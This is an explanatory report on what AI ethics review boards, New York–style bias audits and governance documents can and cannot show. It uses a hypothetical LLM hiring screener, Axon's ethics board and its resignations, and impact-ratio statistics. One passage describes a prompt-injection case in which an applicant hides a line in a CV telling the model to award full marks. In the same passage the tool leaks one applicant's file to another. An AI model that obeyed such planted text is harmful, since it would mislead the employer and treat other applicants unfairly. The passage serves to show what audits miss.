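# The limits of AI ethics reviews, bias audits and governance documents in managing AI risk

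## The three kinds of tool and what each is meant to show

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence have to decide which systems to allow, check how those systems treat people, and be able to show afterwards who decided what. Most rely on some mix of three tools. An ethics review board is an internal or external committee that examines AI projects and advises on or approves them. A bias audit, usually conducted by an outside party, measures how a system's outcomes differ between demographic groups. Governance documents record how people assessed a system and who is responsible for it. They include policies, impact assessments, inventories, risk registers, certificates and the "model cards" in which developers describe a model's purpose, tests and known weaknesses.

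A common criticism of these tools is that they suit stable systems but fail when models, uses and capabilities change quickly. To judge this criticism, readers need to know what each tool produces and what its output is evidence of.

### One hiring tool, three kinds of check

Suppose an employer with an office in New York City receives several thousand applications a year for customer-service jobs. It buys access from an AI company to a large language model, a program that has been trained on huge quantities of text and can produce a written assessment of a CV. The employer's engineers build a screening tool around the model. They write its instructions, have it score each application from 0 to 100, set a cut-off at 70 and connect the scores to the applicant database. Recruiters read the applications above the cut-off, and nobody reads the rest.

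The review board judges the plan before launch. The hiring team sends the board a proposal, and members might ask what happens to an applicant with a four-year gap in her CV, or whether the company could explain a score to someone it had turned down. The board then approves the proposal, refuses it or sets a condition, such as requiring a recruiter to read every fiftieth rejected application.

A bias audit measures a tool's results. The auditor uses records of who applied and who cleared the cut-off to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advanced. Dividing that rate by the rate of the group selected most often gives the impact ratio. New York City requires an audit before an employer first uses such a tool, so the employer has no records of its own yet. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*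 (2023), a set of answers for employers, allows the auditor to use other employers' records of the same tool or test data instead. No other employer uses this employer's tool, so the auditor has to use test data.

Every step produces documents. The provider supplies a model card when the company buys the tool. The hiring team fills in an impact assessment for the board, and someone enters the tool in the company's inventory of AI systems. The risk register lists the remaining dangers and names a manager for each, and the company posts a summary of the audit on its careers page. A year later, these documents are most of what anyone can still inspect.

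### Where the tools came from

Company ethics boards descend from the committees that approve medical and psychological research on human beings. The United States wrote those committees into law in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had for decades left Black men with syphilis untreated. A research committee reviews a study's protocol, and researchers must normally return to the committee for approval before they change it. A company that sets up an AI board adopts the initial review, but it can decide whether its staff must also return to the board before changing a project.

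The bias audit comes from US employment discrimination law. In 1971 the Supreme Court held, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, that an employer could break the law by using a test that shut out Black applicants and had no bearing on the job, even if the employer had not intended to discriminate. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rough guideline that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The calculation was typically applied to a written exam, which stayed the same until the employer replaced it.

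The idea of an outsider vouching for an organisation's records comes from financial auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) openly borrows it, arguing that AI auditors should assure the public that a company governs its algorithms properly, just as financial auditors assure investors that its accounts are in order. The comparison is imperfect because a financial audit covers a year that has already ended. The paper's six authors all list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that sells algorithm audits, so they have both experience of the work and an interest in it.

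Much of the paperwork has a closer precedent in banking. In a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve told banks to keep inventories of the models behind their lending and trading, to document them, and to have people other than the builders test them. Lam and colleagues class this as internal audit, a form of self-assessment. SR 11-7 made the most provision for change of all these precedents, because the Federal Reserve also told banks to keep monitoring models in use.

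The word "audit" now covers several kinds of examination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who picks and pays them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation, an external auditor is independent but works for it under contract, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, has no obligation to it. The paper also separates retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective ones, which test a system before release or on situations that have not yet come up. The New York bias audit is normally external and retrospective, because the employer hires an auditor to examine its past records.

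### Three claims that people confuse

A company that says it has "AI governance in place" may mean that a procedure exists, that its staff followed the procedure, or that the procedure reduced harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Showing that a procedure exists is cheap. A policy document does it, and so does a board's charter.

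To show that staff followed the procedure, a company needs records made at the time, preferably checked by an outsider. In the running case, these are minutes showing that the board met before launch and a log showing that recruiters read every fiftieth rejected application. Lam and colleagues base their whole scheme on this kind of checking, which they call "indirect verification". The company does its own testing, then gives the auditor the evidence to judge against published criteria. They argue that an auditor who ran the tests would be too close to them to judge them impartially, but concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. That concession matters because an auditor who sees only what the company submits depends on the company's candour.

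Showing that a procedure reduced harm requires comparing outcomes with and without it. A bias audit comes closest because it measures outcomes, but a single audit measures them on only one date. If the impact ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.85 between two yearly audits, the board's condition may have caused the rise, but so may a different mix of applicants or a new version of the model. The employer could test this by running the old and new set-ups on the same applications, but that is an experiment, which none of the three tools ordinarily includes. Board minutes and risk registers cannot detect a change in outcomes, though they can help explain one.

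New York's law separates the claims more clearly than most company statements do. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law requires an audit but no specific action on its results, even if they suggest that the tool disadvantages some group. An employer that has its tool audited on time and publishes the results in full therefore complies with the audit law, however poor the ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Lam and colleagues, by contrast, think an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that readers can act on. They distinguish this from an impact assessment, which produces an open-ended list of risks.

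### Who controls what

European law divides responsibility between the provider, which builds a model or system and controls changes to it, and the deployer, which uses a system in its own decisions or products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls them developers and users. In the running case, the AI company is the model's provider and the employer is the deployer. One organisation can hold both roles. Because the employer built the screening tool itself, European law would probably treat it as the tool's provider too. Many employers instead buy a finished tool from a vendor, in which case the vendor is the provider of the system and the AI company is the provider of the model inside it.

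The model is the trained program that reads an application and produces a score. The system is everything that determines the applicant's outcome, including the instructions, the cut-off, the database and the recruiter. The impact ratio may change if the employer raises the cut-off from 70 to 80, even though the model is the same, or if the provider replaces the model, even though the employer has changed nothing. A provider's fairness test of its model therefore cannot replace an audit of the hiring system, and a good audit of the hiring system is weak evidence about the same model in a hospital.

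Lawmakers have divided duties between providers and deployers in different ways. New York makes the employer alone responsible for having an audit, though a vendor may arrange one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers (Colorado's word for providers), from January 2027, to tell deployers what their technology is for, what categories of data it was trained on and what its known limits are. Developers must also notify deployers of any "material update", meaning a new version, patch or change of settings that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to affect the outputs in a way that matters for the intended use.

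That duty binds a developer only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for influencing decisions of this kind. In the running case, an AI company that sells a general-purpose model under a contract that doesn't mention hiring may not have to notify the employer when the model changes. Developers and deployers still cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

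### What the law requires in December 2026

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits, was the first law of its kind in the nation, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Enforcement has been weak, but WilmerHale expects the responsible agency to become more aggressive (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

The states that followed have mostly required notice instead of review. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law under which an employer violates civil rights if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect or if it fails to tell employees about the AI. Connecticut modeled its law on New York's but dropped the audit and kept the disclosure requirement, although courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in lawsuits.

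Colorado went furthest in this direction. Its 2024 AI Act would have required risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. Legislators repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with requirements for notices, explanations after an adverse decision and a right to ask for human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the replacement's start date. In late October, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the final rules would arrive only just before businesses had to comply.

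The Colorado law's start date still stood on 20 November. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the law with California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day. California's rules cover a tool only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The employer's tool is used that way for applications below the cut-off, which nobody reads. Colorado's law covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so it would probably also cover the tool's use on applications that recruiters read.

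The European Union's AI Act requires much more than any of these, but its requirements for hiring tools take effect later. It counts hiring among its "high-risk" uses, and Cen and Alur describe the conformity assessment that high-risk systems must undergo before release and again after any substantial modification. An amending regulation in July 2026 postponed these duties, which had been due to apply to hiring tools that August, the National Law Review reports. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to write technical standards, and providers who follow them will be presumed to conform, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

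| Law or standard | Position in early December 2026 | Main demand in the running case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force; enforcement since 5 July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026; detailed rules postponed | No discriminatory effect; notice to employees | Cunningham and Witt |
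| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation, human review, records for three years | Colorado General Assembly |
| California, automated-decision rules | Start 1 January 2027 | Notice before use; opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions for some hiring tools | Zweifel-Keegan |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | Starts 1 October 2027 | Written notice to applicants and employees | Cunningham and Witt |
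| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Conformity assessment; duties on provider and deployer | European Commission |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; published December 2023 | A management system for AI, open to certification | |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary; published January 2023 | Guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risk | |

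Of the laws in the table, only New York's requires a bias audit. None requires an ethics board, and organisations set these up by choice.

ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out how an organisation should assign roles in its AI work, how staff should assess risks and how managers should review the results. A company can pay a certification body to check that it does so. The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers no certificate and groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Both are voluntary, but Goodwin expects businesses in Colorado to use governance frameworks and standards to show that they took reasonable care. If courts and regulators accept such evidence, a certificate will carry legal weight in disputes about harm, even though it shows only that a procedure exists and that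 people follow it.

### The argument against relying on them

The criticism of these tools has two parts, and either could be right without the other.

One part of the argument is that the system can change after it is reviewed. The board approves the employer's tool in January, and the auditor measures it the same month. In May the provider retires the model and moves its customers to a successor. In July the engineers rewrite the instructions, and by September managers are using the scores to decide promotions. The employer may rely on the audit for a year from the date of the work, so in November the audit is still current even though it measured a version no longer in use. Whether this matters depends on how much the results change. A successor model might reproduce the old ratios almost exactly, which would make the outdated audit harmless, so the argument needs evidence about the size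 of such changes as well as their number.

New uses of a tool can also create risks that a bias audit doesn't measure. Suppose the employer lets the tool write to candidates, look up their work history on the web and book interviews. An applicant can now hide a line in a CV that instructs the model to award full marks, and the tool can send one person's file to another. The impact ratio could stay at 0.95 despite both failures. Repeating the audit every night would account for changes to the model but still miss both problems. A much broader review, done once before launch, might catch them and then go out of date in May.

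## Ethics boards and review committees

The ethics review board is responsible for the broad review before launch that might catch a hidden line in a CV. A bias audit follows a formula, but board members can ask any question, including whether the employer should let software reject people whose applications nobody reads. The effect of asking depends on what the hiring team has already told the board and whether anybody has to act on the answer.

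### From proposal to decision

Most boards work in private, so descriptions of their process are scarce. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort's *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who build, use or evaluate AI systems, eight of whom worked with some kind of review board. The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) gives a view from the members' side. It was written by eleven outside advisers to Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras.

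A review starts when developers bring a system to the board. Some organisations require this for every model. At one health organisation in the interviews, review is voluntary, so the board sees only the projects whose developers thought they needed advice.

Four of the interviewees described boards that mostly read documentation and technical reports in their own time and hold few meetings. One organisation used to make every developer present in person but stopped because it could not coordinate everyone's schedules. Axon promised its board more information than most organisations did: an explanation of what each algorithm was for and how people might misuse it, a description of the training data, and a list of the inputs. Members also sent written questions to engineers and got detailed answers. At first, Axon's presentations were so thorough that they left little time in meetings for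 discussion. The company later sent short videos in advance.

Timing matters as much as disclosure. The Axon board wanted to see products before design began, because changes become too expensive later. In the running case, a board that hears about the screening tool during planning can ask the employer to have the model sort applications for recruiters instead of rejecting any. A week before launch, the board can realistically ask only for something like the check on every fiftieth rejection.

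Reviews also take time. An interviewee in finance told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health said that reviews of tools used with electronic health records took more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. If the employer's board had started a review of that length in January, it would still have been under way when the provider retired the model in May. The Axon board concluded that it could not meaningfully vet every product or update the company brought to market.

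Some ethics boards have the power to decide the outcome of a review, while others can only advise. When a company ignores an advisory board's recommendation, the board's members can appeal to senior managers, speak publicly as far as their confidentiality agreements allow, or resign.

### Eight boards and how they judge themselves

The table sets out the eight boards as their staff described them to Hadley and colleagues in the summer of 2023.

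| Sector | What the board reviews | Power to decide | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects, according to risk | None | Not specified |
| Technology | Documentation | None | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; issues caught before deployment |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide | Registered tools; reviews and their outcomes |
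| Health | Whatever developers ask it to | None | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, in a depth that depends on risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Everything, in a depth that depends on risk | Consensus | No public failures |

The figure of eight out of 17 doesn't show how common such boards are, because the researchers looked for people likely to take part in responsible-AI work and recruited some of them at an academic conference on fairness. Only three interviewees discussed using generative AI in their work, so the study mostly describes the review of older kinds of model. It does show that boards with the same label can have very different powers. One board can stop any model in the organisation, and another reads documents and offers an opinion.

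The measures in the last column are the weakest part. Nobody in the study could name a threshold for success, and most of the measures count the board's own activity, such as how many reviews it completed. A rise in issues caught could mean that the board got better at finding them or that the proposals got worse.

A lack of public failures is at least an outcome outside the company, but it is weak evidence that an ethics board works, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a company without a board had a 10 per cent chance of a public failure each year, and a good board would halve it. The chance of three years without a public failure would be about 73 per cent without the board and 86 per cent with it, so an outsider who saw only those three years could hardly tell whether the company had the board. The measure also misses harms that never become public. For example, an applicant whom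 a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually has no way of finding out.

Hadley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that boards are among the more impactful forms of internal governance. They base this on what practitioners use and prefer, since the study did not measure outcomes. A company could get better evidence by adding proposals with known flaws to the board's queue, without telling the board, and counting how many it caught. This test would be inexpensive, though it would measure detection rather than harm.

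One interviewee said responsible-AI teams were often among the first to lose their jobs because performance reviews don't capture disasters that were avoided. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees named the tension between review and profit as a challenge, and seven said colleagues thought governance lost the company money by slowing development.

Seven interviewees said it was difficult to monitor systems already in use. But some health and finance organisations tracked the share of deployed tools that had completed a quarterly or annual monitoring review, so committees can continue their oversight after launch. Regulators in those industries already expected such checks. Ten interviewees thought AI review worked best when organisations added it to existing controls of this kind.

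### What the design of a board changes

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company that develops advanced AI has in setting up such a board. Its arguments draw on existing examples and general corporate governance, and it has no data on which designs reduce harm.

Schuett and colleagues first consider a board's legal form. An internal board consists of employees, who hear things informally and know how the company works. But management can dissolve it at will, and members who oppose a profitable product may suffer for it. An external board is a separate body with a contract. It is more independent, but relies on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real powers, because it would limit the companies' own power.

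Of the external designs described, the most elaborate is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts that Facebook and Instagram have removed or left up. Meta pays several years' funding in advance into a trust, which funds a company that contracts the members. The annual budget is $20 million. This arrangement makes it harder for Meta to use money as leverage against a decision it dislikes. Axon, by contrast, paid its board members directly, giving each $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two meetings.

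As of 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no ethics board other than Meta's Oversight Board whose decisions were legally binding. Meta signed a contract that gives the board's rulings legal force. Five boards in Hadley and colleagues' interviews could also stop a project, but their power was not of this legal kind. A hospital's internal committee can stop a tool because the hospital's managers back it, and they could withdraw that backing. One interviewee's view, in Hadley and colleagues' paraphrase, was "If your boss cares, you care." Even a contract has limits, since a company can break it and pay the penalty.

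A board's information rights determine what information it can use. A company may withhold facts, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources and cultivate a few trusted employees. Axon's board had a formal version of this, in which employees with concerns could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command or to a designated board member.

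Membership affects what a board notices. Larger boards can take more cases and bring in more perspectives, but they find it harder to agree. The rules for calling a meeting also matter. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board which meets only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency. These rules matter a great deal when a system changes. If the employer's board meets twice a year and only managers can call an extra session, it may never review the replacement of the model in May.

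A board can also increase risk. If engineers assume the board will catch problems, they may test less carefully, and a part-time board that does little more than a basic check will not make up for that.

### Axon and the limits of advice

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on products but gave it no power to approve them. That April, a coalition of civil rights groups wrote to the board's new members and urged them to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical under any circumstances.

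The board took a narrower position, advising in June 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It wrote that police should not use the technology there at least until it became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board left open whether its use could ever be justified after that. It also asked Axon to commit to not developing products that match faces to a database. Axon announced on 27 June that it would keep the technology off its cameras, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

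Axon's decision against face matching is the best-known case of a company following its ethics board, but Axon gave up fairly little. It had told the board's members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and battery life prevented scanning faces throughout an officer's shift. The board had ruled out a future product, which is easier than cancelling one that a team has already built.

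The armed drone was a harder test. Axon raised the idea with the board more than a year before the dispute became public. It proposed a small pilot in which police would use a drone carrying a Taser only when it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even this limited pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need.

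After the mass shootings in Buffalo and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced on 2 June 2022 that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to live-streaming cameras. The board had never considered this use. Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the board, said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (September 2023) that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Axon's announcement, which Police Magazine carried, acknowledged that a majority of the board had advised against proceeding.

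On 6 June nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon’s ability to be a responsible partner". The Markup put the board's size at twelve, while the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) put it at thirteen. PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022) reported that Axon paused the drone project the day of the resignations.

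The resignations stopped the project, at least for a time, after the board's vote had failed to. The members had influence because they were well known and free to speak about a product once Axon had made it public, but they could resign only once. That September Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on a limited number of products a year. A year later, The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, that Axon's website carried no reports by it, and that the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon had meanwhile bought a drone manufacturer and said it was still exploring the armed drone, though it had none for sale.

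### Face recognition returns

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore the cameras. The software compared the recorded faces with a list of 6,341 people the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and with another list of 724 people with serious criminal warrants. These figures come from *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Officers received no alerts during the trial, and trained staff reviewed possible matches afterwards.

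Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial early field research and "not a launch". He argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019 and oversight clearer. These arguments address only part of what the old board had asked for. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy disproportionately for darker-skinned people. Friedman said that the company should disclose its evaluations and that he wanted more evidence of improvement.

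The 2019 advice was to wait until the technology worked better. Such advice needs a reviewer who is still in place when the company says the condition has been met, but the board that set this condition was gone. Smith mentioned "insights" from the new council without explaining what they were, so readers of his post cannot tell whether the council agreed, objected or asked for changes.

Other bodies did look at the Edmonton trial. The city's police commission reviewed it in September 2025 and raised no objection, reasoning that it was only a proof of concept, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on 2 December, the day the police announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported the police's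 argument that the rules required them to submit the assessment but not to wait for a response. The commissioner was still reviewing the assessment in mid-April 2026, after the trial had ended, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The police commission's chair expected a police report before any further action.

Calling the project a trial lowered the standard of review, even though the cameras scanned real people's faces in public. There is a reasonable case for this, because nobody can find out how such a system performs on patrol in an Edmonton winter without trying it there. But a trial is also the easiest stage at which to stop a project, and the Edmonton trial ended before the privacy commissioner had finished reviewing it.

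### Are the boards just for show?

"Ethics washing" means using ethical principles or bodies for public relations without changing the company's conduct. Four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees worried about governance being used as marketing or performance, and some boards seem to justify that worry.

The usual example is the eight-member external council on advanced technology that Google announced in 2019. It was to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned against two of the appointments, one member publicly resigned in protest at how Google had set the council up, and Google closed it a week after the announcement. Schuett and colleagues take the case as a warning about choosing members. It is poor evidence on whether such a council can restrain a company, because this one never reviewed anything. Axon's board lasted four years before breaking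 up in a dispute over power.

A fairer test of the charge is whether a company ever gave up something it wanted because its board objected. Axon did so when it kept face recognition off its cameras for six years and withdrew a software tool that collected data from social media sites. The evidence for the board's part in these decisions comes largely from its own members, who had reason to think their work mattered. However, they repeated the claim in a letter explaining why they no longer trusted the company, when they had little reason to flatter it. The five boards in the interviews with power to stop a project may have done as much or more, but Hadley and colleagues don't report how often they refused one.

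The charge against Axon looks wrong for 2018 to 2022 but has been much harder to answer since. The company can still refer to an ethics council when it announces a product, but the public has less information to check what the council contributed. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine members who resigned, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a backstop. The drone episode supports his view, because Axon broke a commitment to consult its board and the members' only remedy was to leave.

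### Whether to build it at all

Boards are most useful on questions that no measurement can settle. The Axon board first described a proposed use, then asked what problem it would solve, then considered the drawbacks, and only then discussed the design. If members could find no meaningful benefit, they ended the discussion, which happened in some cases.

The board considered scanning faces to find people with open arrest warrants. An audit of such a system would compare error rates between groups. The board pointed out that most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences, and that the databases contain large racial and economic disparities. Even a system that never misidentified anyone would send police after many people who posed little danger, and those people would be disproportionately poor or Black. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be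 coupled with body-worn cameras* goes further, arguing that the combination turns a device meant to hold police to account into a tool for watching the public, an objection that better accuracy does not address.

In the running example, even a good impact ratio has no bearing on whether a company should reject applicants without anyone reading their applications, or on what it owes someone with a four-year gap in her CV.

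The answers to such questions depend on who is asked. The Axon board split 8 to 4 on the drone pilot, and it only postponed live face recognition on body cameras, which the civil rights coalition would have ruled out permanently. Because the board's advice on face recognition rested on accuracy, it became open to challenge as soon as Axon could argue that accuracy had improved. An objection to the purpose would have applied equally to the 2025 software. Objections to a purpose can also go out of date, however, if the proposed use changes. The board had examined a drone for armed confrontations with police, and within weeks Axon was proposing one for schools.

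## How a bias audit is calculated and what the figures leave out

After an ethics board has debated whether a product should exist, an auditor working under New York's law applies a formula to a list of applicants. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. Most of the difficulty lies in the list, because the published figures depend on whose applications it contains and how much the auditor knows about those applicants.

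### Rates and ratios

New York treats tools that select applicants differently from tools that only score them. If a tool advances people, or sorts them into classes such as "recommended" and "not recommended", the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = applicants the tool advanced ÷ applicants it assessed

If the tool produces only scores, the auditor first finds the median, the score that splits the whole sample into halves. Each group then gets a scoring rate:

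scoring rate = applicants who scored above the median ÷ applicants the tool assessed

Either rate leads to the same last step:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

According to the National Law Review, the auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations of the two, such as Asian women and Black men.

*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 analysis of the published New York audits by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which gives 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

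That result just passes the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, would have had a reason to look further.

The formula assumes that being selected benefits the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues had to set aside two tools for which this was not true, one of them a plagiarism detector. If such a detector flags 10% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 1 and the men's is 0.5, so a hasty reader would conclude that the men were disadvantaged.

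The ratio also makes a disparity look smaller when a tool advances nearly everyone. A tool that advances 96% of men and 80% of women has an impact ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. But it rejects 4% of the men and 20% of the women, so its rejection rate for women is five times its rate for men.

### How certain a ratio is

With only a hundred people in each group, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even if the tool treated men and women exactly alike, about one audit in six would show a gap at least that large.

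In a larger example, the tool assesses 10,000 men and 10,000 women and advances 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.9, which passes comfortably, but chance alone would produce a gap that size less than once in a hundred billion audits. The tool also advances 500 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, compared with ten fewer in the small example.

In the small example, the 95% confidence interval (the usual statistical range for a true value given the data) runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disparity to a slight advantage for women. In the large example, it runs from about 0.87 to 0.93, so the disparity is real but smaller than the four-fifths rule is meant to catch. Whether the tool should pass depends on whether the standard is equal treatment or something close to it.

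The final rule from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) requires the published summary of a bias audit to include the number of applicants in each category, but not a confidence interval. Readers who know how can calculate one from the published figures.

The rule mentions statistics in one place, where it lets an auditor use test data if the employer's records are too thin for a "statistically significant" audit. Cen and Alur point out that the rule never defines the phrase and that the requirement may be impossible to meet. A significance test can only reject a starting assumption. If the auditor starts by assuming that the tool complies, and it does, no amount of data can provide statistically significant confirmation.

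The starting assumption also affects how much data an employer will want to hand over. Suppose the standard is a ratio of at least 0.8. If the auditor presumes compliance, the small example passes, because its data cannot rule out a true ratio above 0.8. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the small example fails, because the true ratio might be 0.59. The large example passes either way. Cen and Alur argue that presuming compliance rewards employers for supplying as little data as they can, while presuming non-compliance would give them a reason to supply plenty.

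### Applicants of unknown race or sex

These calculations depend on the auditor knowing each applicant's race and sex, but many applicants don't state them and some employers never ask. New York's rule forbids auditors from inferring race or sex from other information, so these applicants are left out of the calculations. The summary only has to report how many were left out.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the people left out of an audit could change its result. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of the 100 women, and the men's rate was 0.5. Suppose another 50 people of unknown sex (x = 50) also applied.

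At one extreme, all x were women and the tool rejected every one of them. The number of women who applied then rises by x while the number advanced stays the same. At the other extreme, all x were women and the tool advanced them all, so both numbers rise by x. The women's true selection rate must lie between the two:

advanced ÷ (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (advanced + x) ÷ (applied + x)

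With these figures, the lower bound is 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, and the upper bound is 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6. Dividing these bounds by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, while the employer's careers page would show 0.8.

(An impact ratio above 1 shouldn't exist under the city's definition. It appears here because the method holds the men's rate fixed as the comparison. If the women's rate really were 0.6, women would become the comparison group and the men's ratio would be 0.83.)

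It is unlikely that all 50 were women. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants split between men and women in the same proportion as the known ones. If half the known applicants were women, 25 of the 50 would be women, and the range would be narrower.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest possible ratio for women | Highest possible ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the city's rule does | 0.80 | 0.80 |
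| Half are women | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| All are women | 0.53 | 1.20 |

An auditor can often do better than this, because the tool's records show what happened to the 50 applicants even if their sex is unknown. Suppose the tool advanced 20 of them and rejected 30. The women's rate must then be between 40 ÷ 130 and 60 ÷ 120. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, the ratio must be between 0.62 and 1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex. New York's law doesn't require this, though it would add only one row to a table.

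For very small groups, the missing data outweigh the recorded data. If four Native Hawaiian applicants are on record and the tool advanced two of them, adding 50 applicants whose race or ethnicity is unknown means the ratio could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.93, so a published ratio for that group is close to meaningless.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for New York audits. They collected all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports by eleven auditing firms. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or kinds of job. The team copied the results into a single dataset and checked each entry against the original. More than once, a printed selection rate didn't match the counts beside it, and they recorded it as printed.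 Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring tools, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

That figure is less damning than it looks because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. In an earlier count of 13 reports, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The samples differ, but the two results are compatible. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did.

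Some of the low ratios must be due to chance. If a tool truly advanced half of every group, and an audit covered 100 applicants in each of the fourteen combinations of race and sex, chance alone would typically produce a highest group rate of about 58% and a lowest of about 42%, a ratio of roughly 0.71. The formula makes this worse because it compares each group with whichever group happened to have the highest rate. The effect is much smaller in large samples. Cen and Alur make the general point that an auditor who runs many tests will get some false alarms unless she corrects for the number of tests.

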